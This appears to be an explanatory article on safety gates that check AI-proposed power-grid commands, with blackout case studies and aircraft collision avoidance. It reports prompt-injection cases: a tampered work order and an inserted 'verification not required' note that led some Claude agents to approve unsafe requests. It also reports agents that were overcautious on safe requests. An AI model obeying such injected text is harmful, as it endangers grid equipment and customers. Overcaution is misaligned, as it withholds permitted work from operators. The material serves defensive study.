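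An AC calculation approaches its answer by repeated approximation and sometimes never reaches one. The gate then has no prediction and should reject the command. *RestoreBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can repair calculations that fail in this way. It gives the agents a quick preliminary check that rejects, for example, a request to raise the voltage at a generator that has already reached its upper limit for reactive power. Even when a calculation is completed, engineers verify the solver's status, the remaining errors in the equations, the voltage and line limits, and the input assumptions before they use the result, according to the tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026).

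### What counts as a safe state

A basic specification for a grid has three parts. No line may carry more than its rating, since an overloaded line heats up and sags. Every generator must stay between its minimum and maximum output. Switching must not create an island, a part of the network cut off from the rest.

Grid operators also impose a requirement called N-1, which means that the grid must be able to lose any single component and stay within its limits. A gate that enforces N-1 has to predict the grid's state after the AI's command and after each single failure that might follow it. Dai and colleagues describe a stricter version, N-1-1, in which planners simulate one failure, allow the prescribed corrections and then simulate another.

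The choice among these specifications can reverse a verdict even on a very small grid. In a grid of three buses, identical lines rated at 120 MW connect each pair. A generator at bus 1 produces 150 MW for a town at bus 3. The path through bus 2 is twice as long as the direct line, so it carries half as much power, which puts 50 MW on that path and 100 MW on the direct line. In the DC model, with *b* set to 1, angles of 100, 50 and 0 at the three buses reproduce these flows.

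| State of the grid | Line 1-3 | Line 1-2 | Line 2-3 | Within ratings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 50 | 50 | Yes |
| After opening line 1-2 | 150 | Open | 0 | No |
| After moving 60 MW of generation to bus 2 | 80 | 10 | 70 | Yes |
| After that move, if line 1-3 then fails | Failed | 90 | 150 | No |

Suppose an AI proposes opening line 1-2. All 150 MW would then flow through the direct line, so the gate rejects the command. In other cases, opening a line can relieve an overload. If the town drew only 108 MW and line 1-2 were rated at 30 MW, that line would be overloaded at 36 MW. Opening it would send all 108 MW through the direct line, which can carry that much.

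Suppose the AI proposes moving 60 MW of generation from bus 1 to bus 2. The three flows become 80, 10 and 70 MW, all well within the ratings, so a gate that checks only the resulting state would release the command. But the plan fails an N-1 check, because if line 1-3 then failed, line 2-3 would have to carry the town's entire 150 MW.

The grid also failed N-1 before the AI did anything. Two lines feed the town, and if one fails the other has to carry everything, so no redispatch between buses 1 and 2 can fix the problem. The operator needs either 30 MW of generation at bus 3 or 30 MW less demand there. A strict N-1 gate would reject every redispatch between the two generators, even one that reduces the load on the busiest line. A designer might instead permit commands that leave the grid no less secure than before, or accept an overload after a failure if operators have a correction ready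 that takes effect before the line overheats. Each specification is reasonable, but they allow different commands.

### A gate for language-model agents

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, August 2026) describes a gate between a language-model agent and a grid's controls. It mainly addresses prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. For example, a tampered work order might tell the agent to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code. The resulting command would be well formed. The gate checks only what a command would do, regardless of where it came from.

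The agent can ask to redispatch generation, open a line, shed a limited amount of load or take no action. The gate first checks the format of the command, including whether the line exists. It then applies the command to a copy of the grid's current state and runs a DC power flow. It releases the command only if the format is valid and the predicted state lies in the safe set *S*.

The set *S* contains the states in which the network is connected and solvable, every line and generator is within its limits, and load shedding stays within separate budgets for the whole grid and for critical customers. If a command fails the check, the gate takes no action on the grid, lists the limits the command would have broken, and passes the decision to a human operator or a separately certified controller. The system is a gate rather than a shield, despite its name, because it doesn't propose a better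 command.

Doing nothing is a weaker fallback on a grid than it was for the water tank. After line 1-3 in the example fails, line 2-3 carries 150 MW and gets hotter while the system waits. The release rule would also block a command to shed 20 MW of demand, because the line would still carry 130 MW and the state would still lie outside *S*. It would release a command to shed 30 MW. A rule for emergencies would also have to release commands that reduce the overload without ending it.

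Rafy proves that no released command takes the grid out of *S*, given three assumptions. Every command must pass through the gate, the equipment must execute only released commands, and the model must predict exactly every quantity used to define *S*. The proof takes a few lines because the conclusion follows almost directly from the release rule. The guarantee depends mostly on the assumption of exact prediction, which a DC model cannot meet on a real grid, where lines have resistance and voltages vary. The guarantee also covers only the requirements in *S*, which do not include N-1, so this gate would release the 60 MW move.

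### What the zero means

Rafy tested the gate on the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard teaching network with five generators and 20 branches (lines and transformers). The network comes without usable line ratings, so Rafy gave each branch a rating of 1.35 times its normal flow or 25 MW, whichever was higher. The test had 1,000 trials with varying demand, and half of the trials represented attacks.

A random generator, not a language model, chose the commands. Rafy set it to pick an unsafe command with a probability of 84% in the attacked trials and 6% in the others, drawing the unsafe commands from the eight most severe options. It produced 421 unsafe commands in the 500 attacked trials. That number reflects the 84% setting and does not measure how often an attacker could mislead a real AI model.

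| Method | Unsafe commands executed in 500 attacked trials | Unsafe commands executed in all 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 421 | 461 |
| Format check only | 421 | 461 |
| Filter for suspicious text | 210 | 250 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 | 0 |

The format check stopped nothing because every command was well formed. The text filter halved the number of unsafe commands in the attacked trials by catching the two styles of attack with obvious wording. It missed disguised instructions and false procedures planted in documents. It also stopped none of the 40 unsafe commands in the ordinary trials, where there was no suspicious text to find. A good reason to check a command's consequences is that such a check works equally well against attacks and mistakes.

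The gate's result of zero unsafe executions is much less informative than it looks, because Rafy decided which commands were unsafe using the same DC model, grid state and limits as the gate. The gate could therefore disagree with Rafy's classifications only if the code had a bug. Rafy acknowledges this and describes the result as showing that the program conforms to its own rule. The paper also gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.76% for unsafe executions, but a larger sample would narrow that interval without providing more evidence about safety on a real grid.

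In a second, more useful experiment, Rafy left the gate's model unchanged and judged the gate's decisions against a grid that differed from the model. In one version, the true demand at each bus differed from the measured demand by a random amount up to a stated maximum. In the other, every line's true capacity was lower than the model assumed. The figures are unsafe acceptance rates.

| Mismatch | 5% | 10% | 20% |
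|---|---|---|---|
| Demand at each bus wrong by up to | 1.94% | 4.02% | 5.63% |
| True line ratings below the modelled ones by | 10.24% | 16.85% | 30.09% |

When every line could carry 20% less than the model assumed, the gate released almost a third of the unsafe commands. In the three-bus example, a line modelled at 120 MW can then carry only 96 MW, so the gate wrongly passes any plan that puts between 96 and 120 MW on it. The model overstates every line's rating, so these errors do more harm than errors in demand, which partly cancel because one bus draws more than the model assumes and another draws less.

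Rafy excluded trials in which the real grid was already unsafe before the command, which removed 159 of the 1,000 trials with the largest ratings error. The 30.09% therefore leaves out cases in which operators would have been running an overloaded grid without knowing it. The rates also depend on which commands the AI proposes. When the ratings are somewhat wrong, the check still rejects commands that break a limit by a wide margin but may accept ones that barely break it. An AI that tries to save money by running lines close to their limits would propose many marginal commands, and could have a higher unsafe acceptance rate than the rate in the experiment.

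The gate never blocked a safe command in this experiment. For the ratings error this was inevitable, since a command that overloads a line rated at 120 MW also overloads one rated at 96 MW. Adding a safety margin would cause false rejections. Setting the gate's limits 20% lower would prevent the unsafe acceptances caused by a ratings error of that size, but it would also rule out the three-bus grid's ordinary state, in which the direct line carries 100 MW, even if the line could carry 120 MW. Rafy leaves this trade-off to the operator. The mismatches were also accidental, and *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) points out that neither this study nor related ones corrupted the evidence that both the agent and the gate rely on.

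### Correcting a command

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a shield that replaces unsafe commands. The commands come from a neural network that learned from rewards which actions keep a simulated grid running (reinforcement learning). Before each command takes effect, the shield simulates the grid's AC power flows one step ahead. If any line would exceed its limit, the shield searches a short list of actions known to relieve overloads and picks the safe one that changes the fewest controls.

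The most demanding test used a 14-bus grid that lost a line during each run. A run lasted at most 200 steps and ended early if the grid collapsed. The figures are averages over 20 runs.

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Interventions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain learned controller | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Learned controller with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level controller with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

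The controller survived three times as long with the shield as without it. Yet peak loading reached 114%, so lines exceeded their limits even with the shield. This is hard to reconcile with Malik's description of safety as enforced at every step. The shield checks the AI's commands, but the overload could have come from the lost line. If no action on the short list removes the overload within one step, the shield has no safe action to choose. Malik's prediction formula also leaves out disturbances such as a sudden change in demand.

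The two-level controller, which chooses among broader switching goals, did best, but the shield intervened only once in every four of its runs, so most of the improvement may come from the controller. Testing a two-level controller without a shield would have settled the question, but the stress test did not include one. On a larger grid that was new to the controllers, all four variants survived all 200 steps, including the plain one without a shield, so that test shows no survival benefit from shielding.

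The paper is also unfinished in places, and its text still includes a note about replacing the figures. The main text describes the search for a corrective action, but the appendix says that the shield replaces a rejected command with no action. It is unclear which version produced the results. The difference matters after a line failure, when doing nothing may be the worst choice.

### Testing whole plans before any of them takes effect

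A grid often needs several changes at once. In *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025), language models write plans that combine switching, batteries and reductions in demand. A planner proposes the steps, and another component carries them out on a copy of the network, using an AC power-flow solver. A validator then checks that the plan has fixed the original problems and caused no new ones, looking for voltages outside their permitted range, overloaded lines and disconnected buses. If the plan has not improved the network's condition, the system restores the copy to its earlier state and the planner tries again. Because a physics solver calculates the flows, the check is stronger than its listing as a "language-model sandbox" in Rafy's comparison of grid agents suggests.

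Zhang and colleagues tested six language models from 2025 on networks of up to 69 buses. Four solved every scenario, while the two smallest solved 63% and 44%. If the validator is reliable, a weaker planner should leave more problems unsolved but shouldn't cause more unsafe commands to reach the grid. The study doesn't test this directly, because it measured how often plans succeeded, not how often the validator caught harmful ones.

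The published pseudocode also differs from the description. It has no step that restores the earlier state, and after the maximum number of attempts it returns the modified network even if violations remain. Anyone connecting such a system to real equipment would need to add a separate final rule for deciding whether to release the commands.

The order of a plan's steps also matters. Suppose a plan for the three-bus grid moves 60 MW of generation to bus 2 and opens line 1-2. The final flows, 90 MW on line 1-3 and 60 MW on line 2-3, are acceptable. If the generation moves first, every state along the way is acceptable too. But if the line opens first, line 1-3 carries 150 MW until the generators have adjusted. A validator that checks only the final state would approve both orders. Grid-Agent's pseudocode runs an analysis after each step, but only to decide whether the problem is solved.

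### The cost of checking a real network

Rafy's gate made 95% of its decisions in less than half a millisecond each, but real networks are far larger. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026), a study with the German transmission operators, used a network of roughly 3,000 buses and 5,000 branches. The N-1 check multiplies the work because it requires predicting a further state for the loss of each branch, or about 5,000 states per command on this network.

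The DC model can give the flows after a line failure without a new power-flow calculation. Each remaining line picks up a fixed share of the failed line's flow, and the network's layout determines the shares in advance. In the three-bus grid after the 60 MW move, the failure of line 1-3 sends all of its 80 MW through bus 2, raising the flows on the other two lines from 10 and 70 MW to 90 and 150 MW. AC power flow has no exact equivalent, so engineers commonly use a quick method to find the most dangerous failures and run the full calculation on those.

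Checking a plan still takes much less computation than finding one. A network with 5,000 branches has about 12.5 million possible pairs of branches to open, and testing each pair against every single failure would take about 60 billion predictions. The German study used a more efficient search. It found a mathematically feasible layout for every case within five hours, with a median of about 34 minutes of processor time, and reduced the simulated volume of redispatch by about 7%.

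When a gate rejects a command, the original problem remains, and someone has to find another answer in time. According to *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026), German operators typically spend about 45 minutes on switching decisions during one planning phase, and Belgian operators aim for under 30. A program therefore has to deliver its proposals within 15 minutes. Some switching problems are small enough to search completely. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026) searched all day-ahead plans under N-1, using operational data from TenneT's Dutch grid, and found useful plans that a faster, approximate search had missed.

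Leaving out some requirements also makes these programs faster. The German model omits some operating constraints. The accelerated MapElites study lists voltage, short-circuit currents and dynamic stability among the requirements for a switching plan, but leaves any further studies needed to operators. A plan from such a program has passed a check on line loads, which is not a full safety check.

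Learned models could save much more computing time. In POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory says operators analyse only a few of the billions of plausible scenarios. Hamann's teams train neural networks on grid data and report speedups of up to a thousandfold in studies for connecting data centres. If such a network replaced the physics solver inside a gate, the gate's result would depend on another AI's accuracy, which the gate was meant to avoid. It is safer to use the network to select scenarios and the solver to check the command in each one.

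### What grid operators use and permit

Control-room operators already use some of this software for advice. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a survey, describes GridOptions as the first decision-support system for corrective switching to be used in real control rooms. Operators use it to plan for the next day's congestion. In the German study, operators said that some proposed actions might not be worth the effort, for example because they would have to coordinate with power-plant staff. The model had no limit that accounted for this effort, and the study concludes that a person should stay involved after the program has finished.

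The large American operators describe a similar role for AI. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, already uses an AI tool to review applications from new power plants. Aftab Khan, its chief strategy officer, sees uses in forecasting, outage planning and operator training, but rules out "autonomous operation of the grid" and calls the operator's discretion more important than ever (Khan 2026, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*). *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, also presents machine learning as a source of real-time recommendations for operators.

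CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partners from six other countries, gives guidance on using AI in the computers that run physical equipment. It says that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions there. It also advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and to have a way to revert to conventional automation or manual control. A gate such as Rafy's partly addresses these concerns, since a physics calculation decides whether a command is safe. But the language model would still be issuing commands to the grid, and the guidance would still call for a person to be involved.

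This is advice, and few binding rules are written for AI. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) reports that, as of August, no US state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations, although Arizona's had opened an inquiry. The national reliability standards apply whatever software a company uses. They require companies to control access to any system that can reach critical grid equipment and to manage changes to it. These requirements are hard to meet with an AI model that its developer updates often. It is unclear whether a violation caused by an AI's decision would bring the same penalties as one caused by a person's.

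In August 2026 EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, announced SAFERai.power, a project to develop a shared risk framework, including levels of autonomy and safeguards for AI systems (EPRI, 2026). T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* lists PJM and NERC, the body that administers the reliability standards, among the founding members.

Record-keeping is a more immediate obstacle. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use, and quotes an expert who says most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. Rafy's gate logs the grid's state, the command, the verdict and the reason for it. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint that depends on the one before, so altering an old entry makes the later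 ones fail to match. The log covers what the AI tried to do and why the gate allowed or blocked it, but not what the AI had read, so an investigator looking for a tampered work order would need a separate record of that.

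## When the grid model or its data are wrong

Rafy chose the model errors in the TwinGridShield mismatch tests, but investigations of real blackouts reveal errors that nobody planned. On 10 August 1996, the grid of western North America broke into four islands and 7.49 million customers lost power. *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999) replayed the event with the standard models that the region's utilities used for planning and operations, and the simulated grid stayed stable.

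### Replaying the 1996 blackout

The disturbance began when a line carrying 1,300 MW sagged close to a tree and short-circuited. Its power moved to other lines and loaded some to 115% of their ratings. About five minutes later, one of those lines sagged into a tree too, and a faulty relay disconnected another. At about the same time, protection equipment malfunctioned at the McNary hydroelectric plant, and thirteen generators there tripped (disconnected automatically) one after another. Power then began to swing back and forth between distant parts of the grid, roughly once every four seconds. The swings stayed the same size for a while, then grew, and 75 seconds after the first McNary trip the main lines between Oregon and California disconnected.

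A power-flow calculation cannot predict such swings, because it finds only the state the grid settles into. Engineers need a dynamic model, which tracks generators, their controls and customers' equipment from moment to moment. In 1996 the most important quantity was damping, the rate at which a swing dies away. If damping is negative, each swing is larger than the one before.

Kosterev and colleagues started their simulation from accurate measurements of the grid early in the event, but the results did not match what happened. The simulated swings died away, the voltages did not decline, and the frequency dipped only 60% as far as it had in reality. The starting state was not the cause, and the engineers had to correct five parts of the model.

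| Part of the grid | In the standard model | On the day |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-current line from the Northwest to southern California | Carried constant power | Reached its control limits as voltages fell; its power began to swing and made the oscillation worse |
| Automatic control of generation | Left out | Raised output at three large dams, which put more load on stressed lines |
| Large steam turbines | Raised output when frequency fell | Gave little immediate help |
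| Voltage controls at plants on and near the lower Columbia River | Lacked important limits and operating modes | Gave limited support, so voltages sagged |
| Customers' loads in the Northwest and Canada | Drew the same current at any voltage | Included many motors, in air conditioners and irrigation pumps |

After the first four corrections, the simulation still had more damping than the real grid, so the engineers changed the model's loads. The corrected model then reproduced the growing swings. Just before the break-up, the recorded damping was −7.62%, so each swing was about 60% larger than the last. The model gave −6.35%, or growth of about 50% per swing.

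The match is close, but the engineers had adjusted the model to fit the same minute and a half that it then reproduced. The load correction is the least certain of the five, because they chose it partly for its effect on the fit. According to slides published by NASPI (2013), a North American group that promotes high-speed grid measurement, engineers can tune load models to reproduce past events accurately, but such models predict future behaviour "only in principle, and not in detail". A gate has to predict what a future command will do, so a good fit to an old blackout supports the gate less strongly than it appears to.

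### How engineers test a grid model

After 1996, the body that coordinated the western grid required power plants to run baseline performance tests and update them every five years. *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (CIGRE US National Committee, 2015) reports that the results were used directly to validate models. In a staged test, engineers change one input, such as a generator's voltage setting, and record how the machine responds. If the model responds differently, they know which machine's model to correct. But the test can't show how that machine interacts with others hundreds of kilometres away, and its results go out of date if someone later changes a setting.

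Replaying a recorded disturbance tests the whole model at once. *Use of PMUs for System Model Validation* (Allen and Kosterev, 2013) describes the procedure. Engineers choose a suitable disturbance, build a power-flow case that matches the grid just before it, run the dynamic model from there and compare the result with the recording. Phasor measurement units (PMUs) take precisely timed measurements many times a second, fast enough to capture a swing. A mandatory North American standard, MOD-033, requires planners to compare both their power-flow and dynamic models with the real system's behaviour at least every two years.

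When the model and the recording disagree, engineers can calibrate the model by adjusting its uncertain parameters until the two match, but several sets of values may match equally well. Suppose a recorded swing shrinks by 10% per cycle, and both generators and customers' motors, such as those in air conditioners, contribute to the damping. Because the recording shows only the total damping, a model in which generators provide all of it fits as well as one in which motors do. The two models give different predictions for a cool night when the air conditioners are off. Recordings from different seasons and operating conditions help engineers distinguish between such models.

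Allen and Kosterev also explain that one successful comparison isn't enough, because new generators and new kinds of load keep arriving and small discrepancies that each seemed insignificant add up. A model can therefore become less accurate without anyone editing it. Some official risk assessments still lack validation. An independent review, Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025*, recommends that Britain's system operator republish its analysis of frequency risks with simulation validation included.

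### The Iberian blackout of 2025

On 28 April 2025, overvoltage caused a blackout across mainland Spain and Portugal. It was the first European blackout of this kind, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. The case shows how a grid can look secure in a conventional check while its power plants are close to disconnecting.

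A lightly loaded high-voltage line can produce more reactive power than it uses, which pushes the voltage up. Generators, and coils called shunt reactors, hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power. In the half hour before the blackout, operators noticed two episodes of power swings and cut exports to France. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) describes how they also switched 11 Spanish lines back into service. These actions damped the swings but raised the voltage, which was still within the permitted range. A gate that checked only damping and steady-state voltage limits would not have rejected them.

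At 12:32, output from large Spanish renewable plants fell by about 500 MW. These plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less as output fell, and the voltage rose further. Less than a minute later, a transformer near Granada tripped on overvoltage protection. The plants behind it had been supplying 355 MW and absorbing 165 MVAr (megavolt-amperes reactive) of reactive power. Losing that absorption raised the voltage elsewhere, more plants tripped, and each trip made the next more likely. The last link to the rest of Europe disconnected 27 seconds after the Granada trip.

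When the Granada transformer tripped, the 400-kilovolt grid was at 417.9 kilovolts, below the upper limit of 420 used in most of Europe and well below Spain's limit of 435. Alalem Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, explain how a plant can trip on overvoltage while the grid's voltage is acceptable. The relays often measure voltage inside the plant or on the plant's side of a transformer, where control rooms generally don't monitor it. The usual N-1 software predicts steady flows and voltages on the transmission grid but leaves out the voltages at these relays and the settings at which they act.

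Plant settings were often wrong. Solar plants and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, electronic converters whose response to a disturbance depends largely on their settings. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, some Spanish plants had overvoltage thresholds below the required level, and some tripped instantly, without the delay that lets a brief spike pass. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that at least ten disconnections did not comply with requirements. A simulation that assumed the required settings would have shown those plants still running after they had disconnected.

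Rooftop solar was mostly invisible to operators. According to pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026), local network companies had no actual production data for generators below 1 MW. Two inverter manufacturers filled part of the gap by volunteering aggregate data, which showed small systems tripping as the transmission voltage rose. Lost rooftop output looks like extra demand to the transmission operator, which partly explains why net demand from local networks rose by about 317 MW in the last minute.

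Missing data also limited the investigation. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying it could not determine why some generators tripped, because their owners had no fault recordings. The panel also couldn't put some events in order because they happened too close together, and it had to estimate the size of others because they happened where transmission operators couldn't see them. Within those limits, its simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that more inertia (the steadying effect of heavy rotating machines) would not have kept the two countries in step with the rest of Europe.

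The panel recommends sharing dynamic models across continental Europe and saving a snapshot of the common grid model promptly after any major event, so that later simulations start from the right state. It also wants operators to verify protection settings and investigate unexpected trips during normal operation. Investigating a minor trip can reveal a wrong setting before it contributes to a blackout.

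Better models might not have prevented the Iberian blackout. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that Spain's operator already knew that renewable plants provided too little voltage support and was waiting for permission to change the rules. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which two Spanish utilities paid for, adds that public reports did not document which prediction tools the Spanish control room had or how they performed. It is therefore unclear whether an operator ignored a warning, received none or had no tool that could give one.

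The blackout also shows how little time a check may have. EPRI says that control-room security tools typically run every five or ten minutes, or when an event or an operator triggers them, and that rapid switching can outpace them. Operators carried out more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. An AI agent could issue commands even faster, so its gate would have to update the model after every command. *The Race between Protection and Control* (2026) reports that the panel found manual voltage control too slow for the last 38 seconds, so referring a rejected command to a person would not have helped then.

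Alalem Albustami and Taha propose a check designed for this kind of failure. For each possible event, such as a trip or a switching action, it predicts the voltage at every overvoltage relay during the short period in which the relay could act. Where a setting or measurement is missing, the method uses a range of possible values, and it flags plants whose data are too poor to support any conclusion about safety. On a simulated 2,000-bus grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, no plant that the method declared safe tripped within that period. They compared the method's results with more detailed simulations, not with recordings from Spain, so the comparison tests the method's calculations better than it tests the model. Detailed simulations can also be wrong, as those of the western American utilities were in 1996.

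### When an AI and its checker read the same records

A gate usually relies on the same measurements and records of the grid as the AI. If the records list a solar unit in the wrong place, the AI may propose a command that looks safe only because of that mistake, and the gate will approve it because its calculation uses the same records. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, and they guard against it by giving the two parts different sources of information.

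Qianxue Xia measured the effect in *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (November 2026). The study simulated a local distribution network, using a standard 123-bus test system with 26 solar installations added. One simulation served as the true network, hidden from the AI and the gates. The operator had a separate model based on records, demand forecasts and a limited set of measurements. Each of the 1,654 cases was a request to increase the output of a few solar units that the operator had held back. More solar output raises the voltage, which had to stay at or below 105% of its nominal value.

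Xia chose requests whose true result would fall just above or below the limit. The ordinary check combined an AC power-flow calculation with standard tests for faulty measurements. With accurate data, its unsafe acceptance and false rejection rates were both 3%, so the network equations were good enough even for close decisions.

In one group of cases, an attacker falsified the data that the solar units reported, which made the network look safer than it was. The ordinary check then approved 95% of the unsafe requests. Lowering the limit by half a percentage point to widen the safety margin still let through 71% of the unsafe requests, and it blocked 51% of the safe ones when the data were accurate.

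### An independent reading and a small trial

Xia's alternative gate also uses readings from customers' smart meters, which do not depend on the solar units' reports. Suppose the operator's model puts the voltage on a street at 103% and predicts that a request will add 1.5 percentage points, bringing it to 104.5%, which is within the limit. If a meter on the street reads 104%, the same rise would bring the voltage to 105.5%, so the gate rejects the request. The gate repeats this calculation at up to four locations where the model predicts the largest rises.

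The reading corrects the present state, *x* in the release rule, but the predicted rise still comes from the model *f*. To test *f*, the gate carries out a quarter or half of the request and measures the actual rise. If half the request should add 0.75 points but the meters show a rise of 1.2, the model is wrong and the gate refers the request to an operator. A meter that reads slightly high by the same amount each time doesn't affect this test, because the error cancels when the gate subtracts the earlier reading from the later one.

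With falsified data, the gate that used both methods approved 3.1% of unsafe requests, and none that would have exceeded the limit by more than half a point. Almost all of this protection came from the meter readings. A gate that used only the trial approved 94% of unsafe requests, because the attack had distorted the figure for the present voltage but left the predicted change nearly correct.

The readings must be able to override the suspect data. Xia fed the same four readings into the operator's state estimator, a program that finds the network state that best fits all the measurements. The estimator weighed them against the false reports, and its estimate moved only about a sixth of the way back to the true state. When Xia calibrated both approaches to the same false rejection rate, the estimator let through 32% of unsafe requests and the direct check let through 8%.

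The combined gate's main drawback was that it rejected 22% of safe requests when the data were accurate. All the safe requests in the study lay within one percentage point of the limit, where a small meter error can change the verdict. The version that used readings alone rejected 21% of safe requests overall, including 56% of those within a quarter of a point of the limit and 1% of those more than three-quarters of a point away. The gate should therefore reject far fewer safe requests in ordinary operation, where many requests are nowhere near the limit. An operator could also reserve it for close cases, because reading the meters on demand takes minutes.

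The 3.1% rate was also measured against attackers who had not designed their data to defeat this gate, and the rate was 20% when attacks were tailored to it.

Errors in records need no attacker. Xia tested six kinds, and the figures are unsafe acceptance rates.

| What the records got wrong | Ordinary check | Meter readings and trial |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the three phases a solar unit is on | 42% | 12% |
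| How strongly a line impedes power | 24% | 10% |
| Whether a solar unit's voltage control is on | 12% | 3% |
| The setting of a voltage regulator | 14% | 1% |
| Whether a capacitor is on | 0% | 0% |
| Which switches are open | 0% | 0% |

Power travels through the network on three separate sets of conductors, called phases, and many small solar units connect to only one. If a unit is listed on the wrong phase, the model predicts the voltage rise on the wrong conductor. Meter readings alone reduced unsafe acceptance from 42% to 28%, and the trial alone reduced it to 21%. Using both reduced it only to 12%, partly because the smart meters' phase labels came from the same faulty records. The meters were independent of the solar units' reports but still relied on the operator's database.

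The ordinary check's zeros in the last two rows overstate how well it performed. The errors were large enough for the standard data tests to detect, but the check then rejected 57% of the safe requests when the capacitor record was wrong and all of them when the switch records were wrong. Operators would have had to find and correct the mistake before the solar units could run normally.

The study covers one simulated network and leaves out changes over time, so its percentages are not estimates for a real utility. It still supports the rule that whoever builds a gate should trace each input to its source, including the inputs to the prediction, and check whether the AI relies on the same source.

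### What the language-model agents did

Xia then had agents based on three of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, decide on the requests. The agents could run the operator's grid model, read smart meters and try part of a request before deciding. Because the grid model misrepresented the grid, Xia expected them to fail in the same way as the ordinary check. A simple program that relied on the grid model did approve every unsafe request when the data were falsified. The agents, however, usually read the meters without being told to, detected that the readings disagreed with the grid model, and reduced, rejected or referred the requests. None of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests took the voltage over the limit.

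They were also overcautious, releasing only 68% to 76% of the requested solar output when the data were accurate and the requests safe. The trusting program released 96% when the independent gate checked its proposals.

When Xia inserted a note saying that verification was not required, Haiku approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter, and Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, none of them where the grid model predicted the largest rise. Opus made no such mistake. Writing the checking procedure into the prompt did not reliably help when the phase records were wrong. Haiku's violations fell from four to one in 23 unsafe requests, while Sonnet's rose from one to four and Opus's from none to two. These numbers are too small to rank the AI models. Across the agents' decisions without instructions, the independent gate removed seven violations and caused none.

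In a final experiment, Haiku and Sonnet could call the independent gate as a tool. The network carried out whatever the agent submitted in the voluntary version, but only commands the gate had approved in the mandatory version. The requirement changed little, because Haiku used the tool in 93% of the voluntary runs and Sonnet in all of them. Out of 164 unsafe requests, Haiku had 10 violations in the voluntary version and 12 in the mandatory one, and Sonnet had 11 and 14. These differences are small enough to be chance. Nearly all the violations came from commands the gate had approved by mistake, mostly because of wrong phase labels.

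Requiring a check matters more when the proposer does not check on its own. Xia ran the same cases with a program that never called the checking tool. The program caused 72 violations when checking was voluntary and none when it was mandatory, in which case the network carried out none of its commands.

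## Aircraft collision avoidance: comparing computed advice with a proven safe region

Xia's meter readings helped because they came from a different source than the solar units' reports. One model can check another in the same way. The aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X takes its advice from a table that a computer optimised using a probabilistic model of encounters. A team that included André Platzer built a second, simpler model, proved where each piece of advice is safe under that model, and compared the table with those safe regions.

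The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to replace TCAS, the system that large airliners carry. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, issues instructions to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, can also issue instructions to turn. Engineers tried compressing the ACAS Xu lookup table into neural networks, and these networks became one of the most studied test cases for proofs about neural networks.

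### How ACAS X chooses its advice

The table comes from a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each state that could follow a given state and action. A state records the distance between the aircraft, their relative height, their speeds and any advisory (instruction to the pilot) already in force. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) explains that the designers gave a large negative score to a near collision (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically). Each advisory has a small negative score, because pilots would not accept a system that interrupts them too often.

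A computer then calculates the scores backwards from the end of the encounter. An action's score is its immediate reward or penalty plus the probability-weighted average of the best scores available at the next step. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the stored scores nearest to the measured state and issues the advisory with the highest score.

Suppose a near collision scores −10,000 and an advisory scores −10. If an advisory would reduce the chance of a near collision from 0.3% to 0.1%, issuing it scores −20 on average and withholding it scores −30, so the system advises the pilot. If the aircraft are farther apart and the advisory would reduce the chance only from 0.05% to 0.02%, issuing it scores −12 and withholding it scores −5, so the system issues nothing, even though the advisory would be slightly safer. Some of the table's choices are therefore deliberate compromises, which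 a strict safety check will reject.

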